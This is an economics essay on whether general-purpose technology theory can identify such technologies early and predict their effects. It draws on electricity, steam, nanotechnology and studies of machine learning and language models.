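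Bekar and colleagues defend the longer list on practical grounds. Several general-purpose technologies are usually in use at once, and they affect one another. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and robots all depend on computers and electricity, and steam engines competed with water wheels and later with electric motors. A theory that allows only one such technology per era can't describe these interactions. These are good reasons for a theorist to use a broad definition, but they leave open whether lean production and electricity have much else in common.

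### Electricity and the six characteristics

In a later review, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey replaced Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three characteristics with six, and went through each of the six for electricity.

1. **It develops together with the technologies that make it work.** Cheap current required generators, transformers and transmission lines, and an advance in any of these made the others more worth improving.
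2. **It makes further inventions possible.** In a steam-powered factory, the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the central drive shaft. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange them in the order of production. Together with tools that could cut hardened steel, this prepared the way for Ford's assembly line.
3. **Some of those inventions transform society.** Ford's factories mass-produced the family car, which helped to create the suburb. Electricity also made possible the computer, then the internet, then social media, which has changed politics.
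4. **It has no close substitutes.** Bekar and colleagues imagine removing electricity and letting everyone turn to the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could stand in for the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer or the electron microscope. The number of technologies that would disappear gives a rough measure of how general electricity has become.
5. **It has a wide range of applications.** Bekar and colleagues invite the reader to notice what stops when a whole city loses power.
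6. **It starts out crude and keeps developing.** People had been working on electricity and magnetism for at least 200 years before the telegraph. Replacing gas lamps and driving streetcars came later, and uses such as electroplating took decades to develop.

The list includes the older criteria. Wide application corresponds to pervasive use, crude beginnings to continuing improvement, and the first three items to complementary innovation. The list also adds a requirement that nothing else can do the job, which excludes more candidates than any other requirement.

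This requirement also depends more than the others on when it is applied. Electricity passes easily today. Removing it in 1890 would have eliminated the telegraph, the telephone and a few streetcar lines, but gas would still have lit the streets and steam would still have driven the mills. Electricity would have looked like a useful improvement with good substitutes. People take time to invent things that depend on a technology, so a young one will often fail this test even if it would pass later.

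### Why growth is not in the definition

Jovanovic and Rousseau define a general-purpose technology as a method important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact", which makes growth part of the definition. Bekar and colleagues object that economists should investigate whether such technologies produce growth rather than settle the question by definition. Older growth models had a similar flaw. They assumed that any advance in technology raised productivity at once, so they could not represent the paradox that Solow noticed.

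Bekar and colleagues use the laser as an example. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, and many products could not exist without them. They say the laser meets the six characteristics of a general-purpose technology, yet it caused none of the upheaval that accompanied most of the others. They explain that lasers fitted into the existing economy, so firms could profit from them without rebuilding factories or reorganising work. Under Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition the laser would not qualify, so the question of why it differed from electricity would not arise.

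*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the spread of electric power in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds that productivity gains varied widely, with no general boost. If a technology had to boost productivity to count as general-purpose, even electricity might qualify in one country and not in another.

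Bekar and colleagues are right to leave growth out of their definition, but it still depends partly on a technology's effects. Their third characteristic requires that some of the inventions a technology makes possible transform society. It is hard to see how lasers can meet this condition if, as Bekar and colleagues also say, lasers needed no major change in the structure of the economy. Lasers could be credited with some of the internet's effects because they carry its traffic through optical fibre, but by that reasoning many other components would also qualify, including the fibre.

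Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of 24 leaves out lasers because it covers only what they call *transforming* general-purpose technologies in their 2005 book. The omission is consistent, but it means they chose the 24 partly for their consequences. Citing the list to show that general-purpose technologies transform economies is therefore circular.

### Do they belong in one class?

Field used the felt-tip pen and the cotton gin to distinguish generality from importance. In *A Great Leap Forward*, his 2011 history of American growth in the Depression years, he also raised more basic doubts about the category of general-purpose technologies.

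People use the pen and the screw everywhere and for many purposes, so Field asked what keeps such trivial technologies from counting as general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues answer that both have close substitutes. This is plainly right about the pen but less convincing about the screw. Nails, rivets and glue also hold things together, but few fasteners other than the screw hold tightly and can still be undone.

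The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) had raised the same problem when the book appeared, asking in a review also headed *Economic Transformations* why the wheel and the engine qualify if the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever don't. He also thought the list mixes two kinds of thing. Electric power and microprocessors are used to produce many other goods, whereas a ship only moves cargo and a printing press only reproduces information, even if the cargo and the information can be almost anything. And he doubted that "factory production" is a technique at all.

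Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions in response. The narrower one requires a technology to have many uses. The wider one, which they prefer, requires only that most of the economy uses it, so it includes the ship and the press. This makes the list consistent without removing Mokyr's distinction, and a language model could fit either side of that distinction. It produces text, as a press does, but software companies also build it into other products, as manufacturers do with a microprocessor.

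Field also complained that several economists treated the dynamo as the invention that mattered, though engineers had been developing it for decades. In his view, it was the steam turbine that made commercial power possible. Bekar and colleagues concede that their earlier book put too much weight on the dynamo of 1867. They now say that a general-purpose technology is the whole developing body of knowledge about how to do something, in this case how to generate and distribute electricity, and never a single device. They regard the turbine as an outside technology that helped.

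Bekar and colleagues apply the same rule to biotechnology. They give the label to the full set of discoveries that let people alter living things, whereas other researchers gave it to one of those discoveries, recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA fragments from different sources. By that rule, unsupervised learning alone would be a component, like the dynamo. The general-purpose technology would be the whole method of building today's models, including the processors, the human-written text and the later training with labels and rewards.

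Field's deepest doubt was whether the histories of steam, electricity and computers are alike enough to justify a common category. Bekar and colleagues admit that the category hides many differences, but say that every abstraction does. Business schools study how individual firms work internally, while economists who want to know how prices respond to competition group the same firms into monopolies and oligopolies. Both approaches are valid because they answer different questions. Economists have built useful growth models that include general-purpose technologies, and Bekar and colleagues consider this enough to justify the term.

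The reply succeeds as a defence of model-building but doesn't help much with prediction. Membership of a class supports conclusions about the features that define it, and the six characteristics include neither a slow start nor a large rise in output. The laser had neither. Hanson infers from steam, electricity and the personal computer that AI will need decades, but the definition doesn't require the slow start those three shared. His inference may still be sound, but it depends on AI resembling those three cases, so Field's question about how alike the cases are applies to it directly.

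### The patent test that electricity failed

All the judgements so far come from historians and economists weighing qualitative evidence. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, tried to use a measurement instead. They sorted American patents from the 1920s, owned by publicly traded companies, into four groups (electrical, chemical, mechanical and other) and examined their citations. Patent applicants must cite the earlier patents their inventions draw on, so citations can be used to trace links between inventions.

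Citations that a patent makes to earlier ones indicate originality, since a patent that cites few predecessors presumably breaks newer ground. Citations that it later receives indicate importance, and their spread across industries indicates generality. The usual index of spread is

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of the later citations that comes from one field. Suppose ten later patents cite an invention. If all ten are chemical, generality is 1 − 1 = 0. If five are chemical, three mechanical and two electrical, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The closer the index is to 1, the more evenly the invention's influence has spread.

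Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. As summarised in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007), they found that electrical patents were broader in scope and more original when granted, but that inventors later cited them less often, from a narrower range of industries and for a shorter time. Only two of the ten most general patents were electrical, and two more used electricity as a power source. Chemistry met the criteria at least as well as electricity. Moser and Nicholas suggested that the scientific advances of the late nineteenth century in general, more than electricity alone, had produced the surge in American productivity in the 1920s.

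Few economists accepted this. Kander and colleagues think patent citations are the wrong measure of generality, because inventors stop citing knowledge once it is general enough to be common. Nobody who patents a lamp or a food mixer today cites an electrical patent from the 1880s. They adapt Solow's remark about computers, writing that "we find electricity everywhere but in the patent statistics". They also object that Moser and Nicholas drew a conclusion about productivity without measuring it.

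Bekar and colleagues add more specific criticisms. Moser and Nicholas counted citations made between 1976 and 2002, about half a century after the patents they studied, so the count misses any influence those patents had in between. They left out computers and communications, where electricity matters most, because they lacked data. Much of what went into some of the most valuable changes, such as rearranging factories around separate motors, was never patented. Their sorting of patents into groups was also open to dispute. One high-scoring patent was for an electric contact made of a silver-copper alloy that resists heat and sparks. Moser and Nicholas attributed its generality to the alloy's chemistry, but a better contact is also an advance in electrical equipment.

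These objections explain why electricity might score low and still be general. They also mean that citations are of little use for identifying old general-purpose technologies, since obscure and universal technologies would both collect few. The measure may work better on young technologies, which inventors still cite, but the record there is mixed. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) used citation measures to search American patents for general-purpose technologies. Petralia (2017) later reviewed the evidence in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* and judged that these measures had not fully captured information technology either.

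Petralia therefore searched the text of patents instead of counting their citations. A program looked for electrical vocabulary in the descriptions and marked any non-electrical patent that contained it as a user of electricity. For example, the 1960 patent for Ampex's magnetic tape recorder cites only communications and mechanical patents, so a citation count would miss its connection with electricity, but its text is full of electrical terms. The share of non-electrical patent classes containing such vocabulary rose from less than 5% in 1850 to more than 80% by the 1930s.

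Petralia also tested the other marks. Electrical patents grew from about 1% of all American patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930, the fastest rise of any major group. To measure complementary innovation, he counted the classes outside a technology's own field that appeared with it on the same patent. Electricity started with the fewest such classes of the four groups and had the most by the beginning of the 1920s. This is his strongest result because it compares electricity with the other groups. The vocabulary count is weaker, since mechanical terms would presumably appear in nearly every class too.

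Kander and colleagues instead examined whether output per unit of energy rose with electricity use in Swedish industries over several decades of the twentieth century. Part of any such rise occurs only because the energy lost in generating electricity is counted at the power station rather than in the industry that uses it. They therefore recalculated the figures as if each industry had burned the fuel itself. The association remained in machinery and chemicals, where electricity had many uses. This suggests that factories gained more than cheaper mechanical power, as the complementary innovation account implies, although energy productivity is a much narrower measure than total factor productivity.

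Petralia argues that a new measure was necessary because, if patent data cannot confirm the two most commonly mentioned examples of general-purpose technologies, either the criteria are impossible to meet or patents are a poor tool. He doesn't consider that electricity might not have been general-purpose after all. In practice, economists assume that electricity qualifies and use it to test their measures. That is a sensible way to calibrate a measure, but it shows only that the measure recognises a case on which nearly everyone already agreed. To be reliable, the measure would also have to reject technologies that looked promising but had little effect.

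### A label that evidence cannot refute

Bekar and colleagues also reject Moser and Nicholas's conclusion for a more general reason. They argue that failing to find evidence that a technology is general-purpose cannot show that it isn't, unless the claim has definite limits. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which someone who looks for an angel and finds none has not proved that angels don't exist, because there may be one elsewhere. Similarly, a historian who documents all six characteristics has shown that a technology is general-purpose, but one who fails to document them has shown only that nobody can yet establish it. A claim with definite limits, such as "there is a visible angel in this room", can be refuted. Bekar and colleagues think the claim that the felt-tip pen is general-purpose can be refuted in this way, because the pen's uses are few enough to list.

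The argument works against Moser and Nicholas, who studied patents covering a small part of electricity's history, but it goes too far as a general rule. Unlike "angels exist", which is a claim about the whole universe, "the laser is a general-purpose technology" is a claim about one known thing, and parts of it are easy to check. A survey can show whether most industries use a technology today. The requirement that it have no close substitutes is the reverse of the angel claim, because a single good substitute for its main uses refutes it and no amount of searching can finally prove it. Bekar and colleagues rely on this kind of refutation when they reject the pen as a general-purpose technology.

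The claim that a technology *will become* general-purpose cannot be refuted unless it specifies a date. A technology that has not spread may spread later, and one with good substitutes may acquire irreplaceable uses, as electricity did after 1890. Because general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree, a supporter can always say that a disappointing candidate is just below the threshold or on its way to crossing it.

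Such a label can still describe the present. Whether machine learning already has all six characteristics, or five of them, depends on how people use it, which anyone can examine. But the definition leaves out the size of the effects, so a forecast of large effects also needs the premise that technologies that looked like this at the same age usually had large effects.

The list of 24 can't supply that premise because it consists almost entirely of successes. If 24 other technologies once looked just as promising and then faded, a promising technology had an even chance of success. If 216 others faded, the chance was one in ten. Nobody has compiled a list of the technologies that faded, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

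A forecast can be tested if it specifies a date and a quantity. The claim that unsupervised learning is the next general-purpose technology specifies neither, so disappointing results cannot refute it. A testable version would be that by 2035 most industries will sell something they could not make without models pretrained on unlabelled data. Because this could turn out to be false, a 2035 survey that confirmed it would be meaningful evidence.

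## Attempts to spot a general-purpose technology early

Economists labelled steam, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, so those cases can't show whether anyone can recognise one in advance. Testing that requires technologies that people labelled early, and so far no early label has clearly proved correct. Machine learning, which several economists had labelled by 2017, may turn out to be the first.

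Among older candidates, biotechnology comes closest to having been spotted early. Bekar and colleagues think its potential was clear early on, and cite a work from 1997. But by then scientists had been joining DNA from different organisms for about 25 years, and drug companies had been selling insulin made this way for 15, so the 1997 judgement partly described what had already happened.

### Nanotechnology

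Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices about 1 to 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and matter at that scale can have properties that larger pieces lack. In January 2000 the White House announced a national nanotechnology research programme under the heading "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". In 2005 Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar included nanotechnology in their list of 24 general-purpose technologies, where it was the only forecast.

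Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, reviewed others' claims that nanotechnology was a general-purpose technology and found the evidence weak. One team had shown that nanotechnology patents covered many subjects, but critics thought the team's definition of nanotechnology was too broad. Another researcher had argued that nanotechnology was general-purpose because it was likely to be disruptive, but had not examined any of the three marks of a general-purpose technology.

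Youtie and her co-authors examined whether nanotechnology showed complementary innovation, continuing improvement and breadth of use. For complementary innovation, they pointed to a chain of products running from materials such as carbon nanotubes, through coatings, to cars, treated clothes and self-cleaning windows. For continuing improvement, they noted that chipmakers were moving from 90-nanometre to 45-nanometre manufacturing between 2005 and 2007. They measured breadth with the generality index of patent citations, on which nanotechnology scored about as high as information technology. They cautioned that economists had designed such tests for technologies with a long record, and that the tests suit new ones poorly.

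In a larger study, *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, Graham and Iacopetta (2008) used American patents from 1975 to 2006. Because no single definition was reliable, they identified nanotechnology patents in three ways, using the US patent office's category, the European office's category and a list of keywords. They then traced which other fields cited these patents. They did the same for information technology, a likely general-purpose technology, and for the combustion engine, which mainly served a single industry. Nanotechnology patents were significantly more general than those in information technology. In the published version, Graham and Iacopetta (2014) concluded that nanotechnology showed both pervasive adoption and the "spawning" of further inventions.

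Later evidence has not supported this. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, in *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, searched American job advertisements, which averaged about 20 million a year. Only 1,143 asked for nanotechnology skills in 2010, and 1,081 did in the first ten months of 2019. Nanotechnology patenting also stalled. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, compared American AI patents with those in other fields, including nanotechnology. They defined AI patents in four ways, so the AI column gives a range.

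| | AI | Nanotechnology | All US patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth in patents, 1990–1999 | 16–26% | 17% | 6% |
| Average yearly growth, 2000–2009 | 6–10% | 9% | 1% |
| Average yearly growth, 2010–2019 | 11–22% | −2% | 8% |
| Generality index, 1990–2019 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Fields that cite an average patent, 1990–2019 | 1.68–2.15 | 2.82 | 1.55 |

In the 2000s, nanotechnology patents were growing about as fast as AI patents and drew citations from more fields. Anyone who ran these tests in 2009 would have had at least as much reason to bet on nanotechnology as on AI. AI then took off, while nanotechnology patenting seems to have stopped growing. The yearly figures vary too much to say confidently that it shrank.

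Part of the mistake comes from the generality index. All American patents together score higher than either technology, because a group that includes every subject gets citations from every field. Counting the fields that cite an average patent avoids this problem, but nanotechnology still comes out well ahead of AI. Another reason may be that nanotechnology is close to chemistry. Youtie and colleagues noted that Hall and Trajtenberg had found that chemical patents tend to be broad whether or not they belong to a general-purpose technology.

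Nanotechnology's supporters could reply that the job figures miss most of it. Today's computer chips are made at the scale of nanometres, but chipmakers probably advertise for chip engineers, not nanotechnologists. If chipmaking counts as nanotechnology, then nanotechnology is in every phone and data centre. Without chips, it is a collection of useful materials. Counting chipmaking would justify calling nanotechnology a general-purpose technology, but only by crediting it with gains that economists already attribute to computing.

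The disappointment with nanotechnology also suggests that shared optimism is not enough to produce a general-purpose technology. Youtie and her co-authors thought such optimism was necessary, because inventors develop complementary products only if they expect the core technology to spread. Nanotechnology had plenty of it, with its own journal from 1990, its own categories at the American, European and Japanese patent offices, a trade association, and a 2003 American law to promote the field.

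Graham and Iacopetta compared nanotechnology with steel, which they also consider general-purpose. They could show how much steel people were using from production in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium, which rose from a combined total of about 125,000 tons in 1861 to 32 million in 1913. For nanotechnology they had only patents, which record what inventors hope will be useful.

### Fuel cells and computers

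A hydrogen fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to produce electricity, with water as its only waste product. It could in principle power vehicles, buildings and portable equipment. Bekar and colleagues name three things that decide whether a candidate succeeds: what it can do, how well it works with other technologies, and how efficiently it does its job. In their view, fuel cells had fallen short on efficiency, at least up to the time they wrote. A list of possible uses would not have revealed this problem, because people could easily think of uses for fuel cells.

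A candidate can also fail because an older technology has a head start. Youtie and colleagues describe a model by Helpman and Trajtenberg in which a new technology would beat the old one if both had the same number of complementary products. But the old one already has many, and if investors doubt that the new one will catch up, they don't build the products it needs. The few firms that did invest in it then fail. Hydrogen cars plausibly face this problem in addition to their cost, because drivers need filling stations and companies are reluctant to build them before there are drivers.

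Early judgements underestimated the computer, whose wide use surprised its makers. Engineers built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery firing tables for the US Army, and completed it in 1945. An early test based on the uses people had in mind would have rejected the computer as a general-purpose technology. Early judgements have therefore both accepted technologies that then stalled and missed one that changed nearly every industry.

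### The missing failures

Without any list of failures such as fuel cells, it is also hard to interpret a promising result in an early test. Suppose, using invented rates, that a test flags 90% of the technologies that will become general-purpose and 30% of those that won't, and that someone applies it to 100 candidates.

| Candidates that will succeed | Successes flagged | Failures flagged | Chance that a flagged candidate succeeds |
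|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 10 of 100 | 9 | 27 | 25% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows. Without knowing how often candidates succeed, no one can tell from the test result whether a flagged technology is likely to succeed.

To avoid studying only the technologies that succeeded, researchers can list candidates while people are still excited about them and then follow all of them, including those that fade. Goldfarb and colleagues came close to doing this. They didn't choose technologies by how well they had done, but started from the "hype cycle", a list of much-discussed technologies that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. Their list includes six that other researchers had called general-purpose: machine learning, cloud computing, blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and the internet of things (everyday equipment connected to networks). By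 their test, machine learning is likely to be a general-purpose technology, cloud computing might be, and the other four probably aren't.

Two out of six would be a success rate of one in three, but six cases are very few, and most were too new in 2019 to judge conclusively. The reasoning is also circular, because the figure comes from an early test and a success rate should help to evaluate such tests.

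### Machine learning in job advertisements

Goldfarb and his co-authors reasoned that firms adopting a new technology have to hire people who understand it, and that their job postings show this years before patents or productivity figures do. They used 202 million American postings from January 2010 to October 2019, supplied by Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market data company. They could match 22 of Gartner's technologies to skills named in the postings.

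Some of the 22 technologies were hard to separate. In 2019, 54% of job postings that asked for natural language processing (software that handles human language) also asked for machine learning. The researchers therefore used machine learning to represent a group of six data technologies, which also includes data science and data mining. They dropped one more technology that overlapped with cloud computing, leaving 16.

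They measured breadth with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 when demand for a skill is spread evenly over all industries and 1 when a single industry has all of it. They calculated it once for all jobs and once for research jobs only, because they reasoned that a firm that hires researchers to work with a technology is trying to invent something with it. The table gives their results for eight of the 16.

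| Technology | Postings, 2010 | Postings, January–October 2019 | Gini, all jobs, 2019 | Research jobs as a share, 2019 | Gini, research jobs, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 7,255 | 152,002 | 0.65 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Cloud computing | 88,591 | 590,189 | 0.62 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics | 18,136 | 105,108 | 0.57 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications | 244,240 | 411,262 | 0.55 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
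| Internet of things | 1,590 | 63,072 | 0.76 | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| 3D printing | 196 | 12,532 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.82 |
| Blockchain | 0 | 15,829 | 0.77 | 3.3% | 0.89 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,143 | 1,081 | 0.90 | 40.8% | 0.94 |

Machine learning ranked only fifth for breadth across all jobs, but it had the most research postings, and these were spread more evenly across industries than those of any other technology. Goldfarb and his co-authors gave the research postings the most weight because they regard invention in the industries that use a technology as the distinguishing feature of general-purpose technologies.

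They also checked their measures against a version of Petralia's patent method. The breadth of hiring for a technology predicted the number and variety of its patents five years later, most strongly for technologies that had fewer than 20 patents in 2010. The share of jobs in research predicted little. This is good evidence that job advertisements give earlier notice than patents do. But nanotechnology's patents looked excellent for years, so a measure that predicts a technology's patents may not predict its economic effects.

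Of the three marks, the test measures pervasive use directly, at least as far as it shows up in hiring. It measures complementary innovation less directly, because job postings record the hiring of researchers, not what they later invent. It barely tests continuing improvement. Goldfarb and his co-authors acknowledge that someone can do research with a tool without improving it, as most microscope users do. They also identified research jobs by skills in research methods and in laboratory, medical and clinical research, so a programmer designing better neural networks might not count as a researcher.

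The test's timing is a more serious limit. In the 2010 data, only telecommunications looked at all like a general-purpose technology, and machine learning did not. The breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, and the researchers had hiring data for seven years after that. Their method therefore recognises a technology once it has started to spread, which is earlier than a historian could but too late to predict it. The researchers acknowledge that quantum computing, which scored badly, may be too young. The test also has no threshold for what counts as a general-purpose technology, so in any group of 16 technologies some will rank highest.

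The results also say little about unsupervised learning. The data end before GPT-3, at a time when most commercial machine learning depended on labels.

### Deep learning in computer science

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, asked whether deep learning had spread from one research field to others. They took about 134,000 computer science and machine learning papers from a public archive of research and kept those they could match to a publication record. They then used a program to sort the papers by groups of words that tend to occur together, so they didn't have to choose keywords in advance. The program identified about 15,000 as deep learning papers.

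They devised a test for each of the three marks.

- **Improvement.** They used growth in the number of papers. Deep learning's share rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards.
- **Pervasive use.** They compared the shares in different branches of computer science. Almost every branch had a larger share of deep-learning papers after 2012, with the biggest increases in computer vision and in machine learning itself.
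- **Complementary innovation.** They used citations. In most branches deep learning made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of papers in general. Its papers received 6.2 citations a year on average, and the others 2.5.

All three results support the same conclusion, but each measure is a weak proxy for the mark it stands for. A growing number of papers shows that researchers are interested in a technology, but it may have stopped improving. Klinger and his co-authors accept that citations may measure only attention. The greatest limitation is that all the fields studied belong to computer science or closely related disciplines. A technology can spread much more easily from image recognition to robotics than from software to farming or construction, and the study doesn't test the harder kind of spread. It supports the claim of generality within one discipline but is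 not evidence of how large the economic effects will be.

Klinger and his co-authors credit deep learning's rise partly to large labelled datasets collected from the web. Like the job-postings study, their study is evidence for machine learning as a whole rather than unsupervised learning in particular.

The choice of definition can change such results. Hötte and colleagues compared four definitions of an AI patent, ranging from a keyword search that finds 67,187 patents to a program trained by the US patent office that finds 595,047. Fewer than 11,000 patents count as AI under all four. AI grew and found uses in many fields under every definition, but its growth had slowed in recent years under two of them and was speeding up under the other two.

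### Tasks that language models could speed up

The third test, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), concerns large language models. These are pretrained on unlabelled text, so this test comes closest to testing the claim about unsupervised learning. In the title, the first "GPTs" refers to the language models and the second to general-purpose technologies. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes the models they assessed.

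"GPTs are GPTs" used O\*NET, an American database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the tasks into three groups: those that a chat assistant alone could speed up this much, those that would also need extra software built on the model, and those that neither would speed up enough. Each occupation then received three scores. The low score counts only the first group, the high score counts the first two in full, and the middle score gives tasks that need extra software half weight.

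For example, if an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a chat assistant could speed up two of them and extra software four more, its low score is 20%, which counts only the first two tasks. Its high score is 60%, which counts all six, and its middle score is 40%, which gives the four software tasks half weight.

On the middle score, about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. These are the study's best-known figures, and they depend on the half weight, which was chosen as a compromise rather than measured. By the human ratings, the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed is 3% on the low score and 49% on the high one. A model alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, and software built on it would raise this to between 47% and 56%.

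The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks when deciding whether a chat assistant alone would be enough, which is not much better than chance. Each said yes for about 15% of tasks, so two raters who picked that many at random would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 answers was 0.22. The human raters knew language models well but came from few occupations, and most did not know which jobs the activities belonged to. Some results look odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

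Eloundou and her co-authors measured potential pervasiveness and did not forecast when firms would adopt the models. They inferred continuing improvement from the models' record rather than measuring it. Their evidence for complementary innovation is that the models alone could substantially speed up about 15% of tasks, while adding software that other people would have to build raises the share to roughly half. Much of that software did not exist when they wrote, so the raters had to imagine it. The ratings also reflect the models of early 2023, and the 15% is probably now too low because later models can do much more.

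Eloundou and colleagues did not compare exposure with actual use, and the early evidence on use is mixed. The Census Bureau found that about 9% of firms used AI in 2025, far fewer than technical potential alone would suggest. Evidence on who uses the models is closer to the predictions. The ratings implied that occupations relying heavily on scientific skills were less exposed, and those relying on programming and writing more so. Baily and colleagues reported that scientists use Claude heavily, which seems to contradict the ratings, but scientists may have been using it for the writing and programming tasks that the raters had marked as exposed.

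## What steam, electricity and computers show about size and timing

Even if people recognised a general-purpose technology early, the size and timing of its effects would still be uncertain. Optimists and sceptics both predict them by analogy with steam, electricity and computers. Economic historians have estimated how much each of these added to growth, so the analogies can be checked against their estimates.

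### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its sources. Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used it to estimate what steam added to output per worker in Britain. A technology contributes in two ways, because workers get more of the equipment and because the equipment gets cheaper to run:

contribution = (equipment's share of national income × growth of equipment per worker) + yearly cost saving as a share of GDP

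In Britain from 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and engine owners earned 2.2% of national income. Economists assume that in a competitive market an input earns roughly what it adds to output, so 1% more steam power raises output by 0.022%. Growth of 3.9% a year therefore added about 0.09 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker.

At constant prices, the annual cost of using a steam engine also fell, from £7.9 per horsepower in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. A saving of £3.9 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years that is 0.05 percentage points a year, which brings the total for steam engines to 0.14 points. The same calculation for railways gives another 0.07.

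Between 1800 and 1830, horsepower per worker also grew by 3.9% a year, but income from engines was then only 0.4% of national income. The same growth rate therefore added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth, about a fifth as much. A new technology can spread quickly for decades and barely affect growth because it starts so small.

The method leaves out spillovers, which are gains that go to people other than the equipment's owners, as when a mill finds a better layout. This lowers its estimates. But it also ignores what investors would have done otherwise, which raises them. Without railways, some of the money would have gone into other useful things, so the economy would not have lost the railways' whole contribution. The economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann allowed for such alternatives when he studied Watt's engine, and concluded that without it British national income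 in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

### Steam

Crafts found that steam added almost nothing to British growth during the industrial revolution. The table gives steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker, in percentage points.

| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
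| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Sixty-one years later, in 1830, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, no more than water wheels did, and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Water power was still cheaper for many users, and the yearly cost of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill was the same as in 1800.

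Engineers later learned that high-pressure steam saved a great deal of coal, but it needed much better boilers, so textile mills could use it profitably only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Early twentieth-century engines burned about a fifteenth as much coal for the same power as the engines in use before Watt. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

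Railways account for most of steam's total contribution between 1830 and 1870. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of 24 general-purpose technologies counts the railway separately, and without it the steam engine never added more than 0.14 percentage points a year. It is reasonable to credit steam with railways as a complementary innovation, but any technology compared with steam should then be credited with its complementary innovations too.

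*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates an upper limit on spillovers from steam by crediting steam with all the growth in total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860. That adds 0.22 percentage points a year to steam's contribution to growth, which is still smaller than that of computers before their boom. The size of the spillovers after 1850 is less certain. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and may have made larger factories worthwhile.

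### Electricity

The Stanford economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument about delay in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". To explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, he pointed out that electricity had looked just as disappointing after twenty years. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, inventors had the light bulb by 1879, but around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

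The reason lay in how factories distributed power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the old system. One steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room. Owners often built their factories on several floors around the engine, and fire could spread through the ceiling holes that the belts passed through.

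Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, and manufacturers took several decades to use it well.

- **One motor for the old shafts.** In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found a single motor turning the shafts for 1,200 looms. The motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced. Electricity let the mill use a distant river, but nothing changed on the factory floor.
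- **One motor for each group of machines.** From the mid to late 1890s, some manufacturers installed short shafts with their own motors, so that they could switch off a group of machines that nobody was using.
- **One motor for each machine.** This arrangement, called unit drive, became widespread in the 1920s. It removed the shafts altogether, and owners could design better factories that needed less capital.

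At first, steam was often the sensible choice. By 1891 engineers had worked out that electricity was usually cheaper for small users of power, while large factories still did better with their own steam engines. Steam provided around 80% of the power that drove factory machinery at the turn of the century. Electricity overtook it by 1920 and provided about 78% by 1929.

Growth in output per hour in American manufacturing then rose from 1.3% a year before 1919 to 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years.

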